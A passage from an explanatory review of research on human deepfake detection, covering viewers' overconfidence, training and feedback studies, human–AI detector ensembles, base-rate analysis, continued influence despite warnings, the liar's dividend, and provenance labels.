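When estimating their total scores, people overestimated slightly in 2021, underestimated by ten points in the 2022 experiment and were about right in the newest one. Xue and colleagues asked for the estimate before the first video, so their participants were predicting their scores without having seen the task. The other two teams asked afterwards. Somoray and Miller suggest that their participants, looking back over 20 videos, remembered that guessing would get ten right and answered accordingly, although they had felt more certain about each single video.

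Overprecision in the confidence ratings for individual videos fell from 20 points to 13 and then to 1, but a change of scale could account for much of the drop. The first two experiments used sliders from 50 to 100, which can exaggerate overconfidence. Xue and colleagues asked "how confident are you about your judgment?" on a scale from 0% to 100%.

This removes one problem but creates another. Someone who is guessing has a 50% chance of being correct but might reasonably report 0% confidence, and would then appear underconfident by 50 points. If everyone understood 0% as "guessing" and 100% as "certain", the average rating of 63.7% would correspond to about 82% on the 2021 scale, and people would be overconfident by 19 points, almost exactly as in 2021. If everyone understood the rating as the probability of being right, they would be overconfident by only one point. The data are compatible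 with either reading or a mixture of both, so the newer result does not overturn the older one.

The difference was clearer when people compared themselves with others. On average, participants placed themselves at the 63rd percentile of American adults for spotting AI videos, though the average rank in any group is the 50th. This overplacement of 12.8 points is the first direct evidence on a form of overconfidence that the 2021 experiment did not measure. One small complication is that Xue and colleagues compared each person's guessed rank among all American adults with their actual rank among the participants. If people who do online studies are better than average at this task, some of them were right to rank themselves highly.

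### Do the worst viewers overrate themselves most?

Somoray and Miller report no Dunning-Kruger effect, but their results agree with the 2021 results when overconfidence is calculated the same way. They found that people with higher scores were slightly more confident, with correlations of 0.18 for the estimated total and 0.22 for the ratings of single videos. Köbis and colleagues instead correlated people's scores with how much they overestimated them, and found a correlation of −0.475 in 2021. Applying that method to the averages and spreads that Somoray and Miller published gives about −0.46.

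Xue and colleagues do report a pattern consistent with the effect. The lowest-scoring quarter of their participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% but got 82%. Low scorers were therefore overconfident and high scorers underconfident, so the average difference between expected and actual scores was near zero. Xue and colleagues also cite an experiment on manipulated videos by Fatima, Wu and Uzun (2026), in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% underconfident.

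Luck exaggerates the difference in scores between the top and bottom quarters. Each person judged 18 videos, so chance would account for roughly 70% of the variation in scores, and the true difference in skill is probably closer to 11 points than to the observed 37. Their expectations differed by 5 points. People seem to know a little about their own ability, but far too little to rely on.

It is less clear whether people can sense when they have misjudged a particular video. In the 2021 experiment, viewers were just as confident when they mistook a deepfake for a real video as when they correctly accepted a real one. In *Looks real, feels fake*, people were less confident when they accepted a deepfake, which suggests they noticed something wrong. Its videos showed famous actors, and already knowing how they look and talk may have helped. But familiarity was not enough in *Seeing, Hearing,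 and Knowing Together* (2026), which also used well-known figures. Participants were about equally confident about deepfakes and real videos, although they judged the real ones more accurately.

The confidence figures from Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cannot settle this, because the researchers derived confidence from the same ratings they used to measure accuracy. A viewer who was certain that a deepfake was real therefore received a very low "confidence" score.

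### Overconfidence and sharing

Overconfident people could spread their errors if they are also more willing to share videos. Xue and colleagues asked participants after each clip how likely they would be to share it with family or friends, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was only 2.4. An increase of one standard deviation in overprecision, about 20 percentage points, was associated with a 0.33-point increase in willingness to share. Overestimation and overplacement were also related to sharing when considered separately, but not after the researchers accounted for all three forms of overconfidence and personal characteristics.

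Greater overprecision was associated with more willingness to share clips that people believed were human-made, and less willingness to share clips they believed were AI-generated. This fits the idea that certainty makes people more willing to act on their judgment.

As Xue and colleagues stress, these are correlations, and they have other possible explanations. Some people give high ratings on any scale, which would connect confidence with sharing even if neither affected the other. For single clips, the measure of overprecision also mixes certainty with error, because someone who is 60% sure scores +60 when wrong and −40 when right. Participants had just judged where each clip came from, so they may have thought more about its source than they would when scrolling through a feed. Xue and colleagues measured stated intentions to share, not actual sharing, and did not ask whether participants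 would present an AI clip as real or send it as a joke.

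## Attempts to help viewers, and what low detection means for disinformation

Köbis and colleagues concluded from their experiment that deepfakes can easily influence people, because people detect them poorly, trust video and overrate their own judgment. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, repeats the concern about overconfidence.

However, the 2021 experiment did not measure influence. The conclusion rests on the assumptions that people do as badly in daily life as they did in the test, and that they believe a fake because they fail to spot it. If both are true, helping people detect fakes should protect them. The bonus and the text on harms had not improved detection, so later researchers tried teaching people instead.

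### Feedback, tips and training

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 40 clips, told them the right answer after each one, and then had them judge the same 40 again. Everyone did this first with clips from FakeAVCeleb, a dataset with faked voices as well as faces, and then with clips from DFDC. The d′ and c values below come from the average error rates.

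| Clips | Viewing | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FakeAVCeleb | First | 63.3% | 51% | 24% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| FakeAVCeleb | Second | 68.0% | 61% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| DFDC | First | 59.5% | 47% | 28% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| DFDC | Second | 68.2% | 61% | 25% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

Hashmi and colleagues leave open whether people got better at telling the clips apart or just became more willing to answer "fake". The table suggests both, since sensitivity rose and the bias toward answering "authentic" shrank.

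But the higher sensitivity may come from memory rather than skill. Someone who remembers that a clip was fake can get it right the second time without seeing anything wrong with it. Remembering the answers to about five of the FakeAVCeleb clips, or eight or nine of the DFDC clips, would account for the whole gain. The researchers did not test anyone on new clips or include a group without feedback. Participants had already received feedback on dozens of clips when they first saw the DFDC ones, yet they scored 59.5%, about the same as untrained viewers in other experiments, which hints that the feedback had not improved their skill. They also changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones on the second viewing, although the website had told them they were right.

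*Spotting fakes* (Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, 2025) repeated Somoray and Miller's test of written tips with the same tips and videos, but with 391 people recruited through a student scheme and the researchers' own contacts. The tips again made no difference to accuracy, which averaged 61%.

In describing their methods, people who read the tips mentioned skin texture and facial movements more often than the others, who more often cited gut feeling and body language. However, the researchers had asked the first group which of the tips helped most, and that question would prompt people to mention skin. It is also unknown whether tips change where people look, because Holmes and colleagues tracked eye movements only in a separate study of 32 people who received no tips. Those viewers looked mainly at the eyes and mouth, with no detectable difference between fake and authentic videos.

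Training has worked much better on still portraits. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people at the Australian National University. As the team explains in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, participants rated about 100 faces on six qualities, such as symmetry and memorability, and learned which faces were AI-generated, but nobody told them how the qualities differed between AI and real faces. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and less memorable, which untrained people often take as signs of a real person. Before training, participants picked the one AI face out of three 40% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, they picked it 80% of the time, on faces they hadn't seen before. A Canadian laboratory got similar results.

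People can also learn from a 15- to 20-minute session explaining which impressions mislead them, as described in University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). In tests with over 600 participants, the session raised performance from below chance to above chance, increased hits and reduced false alarms. Participants still showed a benefit in a surprise test 20 days later. Training people to look for faults such as misaligned teeth or mismatched earrings appears to help less. In University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, typical viewers reached only 51% after such training, although super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, reached 64%.

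None of this establishes that people can learn to spot deepfake videos. The Australian training used faces from one generator, StyleGAN3, and ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists as an open question whether the training works on faces from other generators. There is particular reason to doubt that it would help with face swaps, because they copy the features of a real person, whose face may be distinctive and asymmetrical.

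### Help from software

In an experiment that Groh's group published in 2022, people judged a video, then saw a classifier's estimate and could revise their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* (Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, although the classifier alone scored only 65%. A classifier that is no more accurate than the person using it can still help if it makes different mistakes.

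In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 200 people and 95 detectors on newer fakes. Half the people judged clips from DF40, a benchmark built from YouTube videos. The other half judged videos that volunteers had filmed on their own devices, along with face-swapped versions of them.

| Who judged | DF40 | Home videos |
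| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

A single viewer with a detection app could not expect 94%, because the researchers got that figure by combining about six human ratings per clip with the detectors' scores afterwards. They gave more weight to judges who had done well on other clips. Most of the gain came from pooling judgments. On the home videos, adding detectors to the human group did not raise accuracy, though it removed the 1% of answers that were confidently wrong. Nobody saw a detector's answer before judging, so the experiment cannot show whether people would know when to trust one.

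Postiglione and colleagues also found that people mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by flagging authentic videos. Flagging authentic videos is especially harmful where fakes are rare.

### Viewers who are not looking for fakes

Participants in most of these tests know that some of the videos are fake. Lovato and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling 2,016 Americans that the study was about communication styles. Each person watched two ten-second DFDC clips and rated things such as the speaker's tone and likability. The researchers then explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the people in the clips were real. Accuracy was 51%. The published counts imply that participants judged about 28% of the deepfakes and 27% of the authentic clips to be fake, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

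Lovato and colleagues compare this with the 66% in Groh's experiment and suggest that expecting fakes makes people better at finding them. That is plausible, but participants in the unprompted study also had to judge from memory, after answering other questions, and might have done badly even if they had watched closely.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) found that a well-made deepfake attracted no extra suspicion when viewers were not warned. They randomly assigned 1,093 people in the UK to groups and showed each person five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 34.1% of the group that saw only authentic clips reported noticing something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of the group that saw one deepfake among the five.

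A third group saw the same clips as the second, but knew that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half picked more than one clip. To succeed, a viewer had to judge all five clips correctly, so even someone who was right about each clip 74% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed only about 22% of the time. But someone who picked one clip at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the 21.6% result is weak evidence of skill.

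Viewers outside the laboratory also know things that participants in these experiments don't, such as who posted a video and whether anyone else is reporting the event. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 195 people judged clips of public figures with 76% accuracy. Those who combined what they saw or heard with what they knew about the person or event tended to do better on authentic videos, but they were not clearly better at catching deepfakes. Context may therefore do more to keep people from doubting real videos than to help them spot fakes.

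### When fakes are rare

How useful a viewer's suspicion is in daily life depends on the base rate, written π below. The share of "fake" answers that are correct is

Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

Suppose that 1 video in 100 is fake and someone watches 10,000 videos, flagging 40.2% of the fakes (H) and 24.9% of the authentic videos (F), as in the 2021 experiment. The viewer flags about 40 of the 100 fakes and about 2,465 of the 9,900 authentic videos, so only 1.6% of the flagged videos are fake. The viewer accepts the other 7,495 or so, of which about 60 are fake, so 99.2% of the accepted videos are authentic.

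One in 100 is only an illustration. Dolhansky and colleagues suggested a share below one in a million for ordinary traffic, which would make nearly every flag wrong. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid, however, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If all of that were deepfake video, 62% of the flags would be right, but his "fake" may include much else. The base rate also varies by setting, so an advertisement in which a celebrity recommends an investment deserves more suspicion than a cousin's holiday video.

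Viewers would probably change their threshold if they knew fakes were rare, so the 2021 rates may not carry over. But a stricter threshold alone wouldn't make their flags reliable. With the same d′ of 0.43, a viewer who wrongly flagged only 1% of authentic videos would catch about 3% of the fakes, which in the example means 3 correct flags and 99 false ones. To make half the flags correct while still catching 40% of the fakes, the viewer would need a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a d′ of about 2.4, more than five times the sensitivity measured in 2021.

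Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for a particular viewer and situation:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If both errors are equally harmful and 1 video in 100 is fake, the best c is about 10.7, which in practice means never calling a video fake. The leaning toward "authentic" in 2021 was therefore far weaker than ideal for this feed. If missing a fake is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c falls to 0. An employee whose boss asks for a bank transfer on a video call has good reason to be suspicious, and can check by phoning back.

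A viewer who rejects a quarter of authentic videos loses a great deal of true information, so training viewers to raise fewer false alarms could be more useful than training them to catch a few extra fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 32 intelligence analysts on still images. After 30 minutes of training, their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they recognised 14.2 points more of the real images.

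### Influence without belief

People can recognise a fake and still let it affect them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The video influenced viewers even when they had been warned. Giving people a further reason to doubt the speaker may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and attacking the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective.

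Political deepfakes can have a similar effect. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a genuine political speech, and others watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters or a moderate Dutch politician attacked immigrants. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks reduced belief further but did not restore the politicians' ratings.

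The damage was limited, however. It was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, didn't change viewers' opinions about the issues, and had largely faded by the end of the week. The speeches were also very out of character, which made them easier to disbelieve, so a plausible fake might do more harm.

Video is not necessarily the most persuasive format, either. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested 443 participants, comparing homemade political deepfakes with the same false stories in text and synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories of scandals and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%, but were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, telling participants the truth afterwards left no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories.

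These results weaken the 2021 conclusion. Better detection would not remove all of a deepfake's influence, and much of that influence does not depend on the video being hard to detect, since a written lie can work about as well. Xue and colleagues' correlations suggest that overconfidence may still matter for what people share.

Real campaigns are harder to assess because nobody can observe how the same public would have behaved without the fake. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so the video did not decide the election, but it is impossible to tell from the result whether it cost her any votes. Counts of fake accounts are also limited, because they measure activity and not how many people believed the accounts. The University of Southampton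 cites a study that found more than seven thousand accounts on X using AI-generated profile pictures to post spam.

### Dismissing real footage

Low detection could also help people who dismiss genuine footage as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether crying misinformation helps politicians in five experiments with over 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some also read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election*, 44% of people in one experiment opposed the politician after reading about the scandal in text, but only 32% to 34% did after also reading the false claim. When people saw the scandal on video, the researchers found no benefit from such claims in most cases.

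Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians could benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. They showed 182 people, recruited through German-language channels, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

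The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Schiff and colleagues compared making false claims about videos with giving no response, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing, which confirms the allegation. Denying the allegation may have done less damage than apologizing. This would fit the finding that the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Familiarity may matter too, since half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers.

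Still, the false claim changed how people saw the footage. On a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 "undecided" and 7 "technically manipulated", the average rose from about 3.7 to 4.7. Even after reading an apology, viewers of one of the politicians were on average undecided about a genuine video. People may tend to judge videos of unknown actors "authentic" in a test, but they evidently won't always trust authentic footage when someone disputes it.

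### Provenance records and labels

A provenance record gives viewers evidence they cannot get by looking. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits. Software can check whether the file still matches the record. This check does not depend on visible faults, so it works equally well for crude and perfect fakes.

The record shows a file's history but not whether a caption describes its events accurately. Many websites and apps strip this data, and most authentic videos never had it, so its absence proves very little. Treating every unsigned video as suspect would again raise false alarms about authentic ones.

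Labels, by contrast, mark what is artificial. China has required them on AI-generated content since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the date from which deepfakes must be disclosed, with lighter rules for obviously artistic or satirical works. Such rules can inform people about fakes from companies and creators who comply, but someone running an anonymous disinformation campaign has good reason not to. The warning experiments also suggest that a label will not fully undo a video's effect on a viewer's opinion. Viewers often cannot confirm a label by looking more closely, so, as Lewis and colleagues point out, it helps only if they trust whoever applied it.

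Provenance may be more useful for defending genuine footage. If a politician calls a recording a deepfake, a broadcaster that signed it when filming can point to the signature, which is stronger evidence than the picture itself. Participants in the German experiment had only the picture to judge by.
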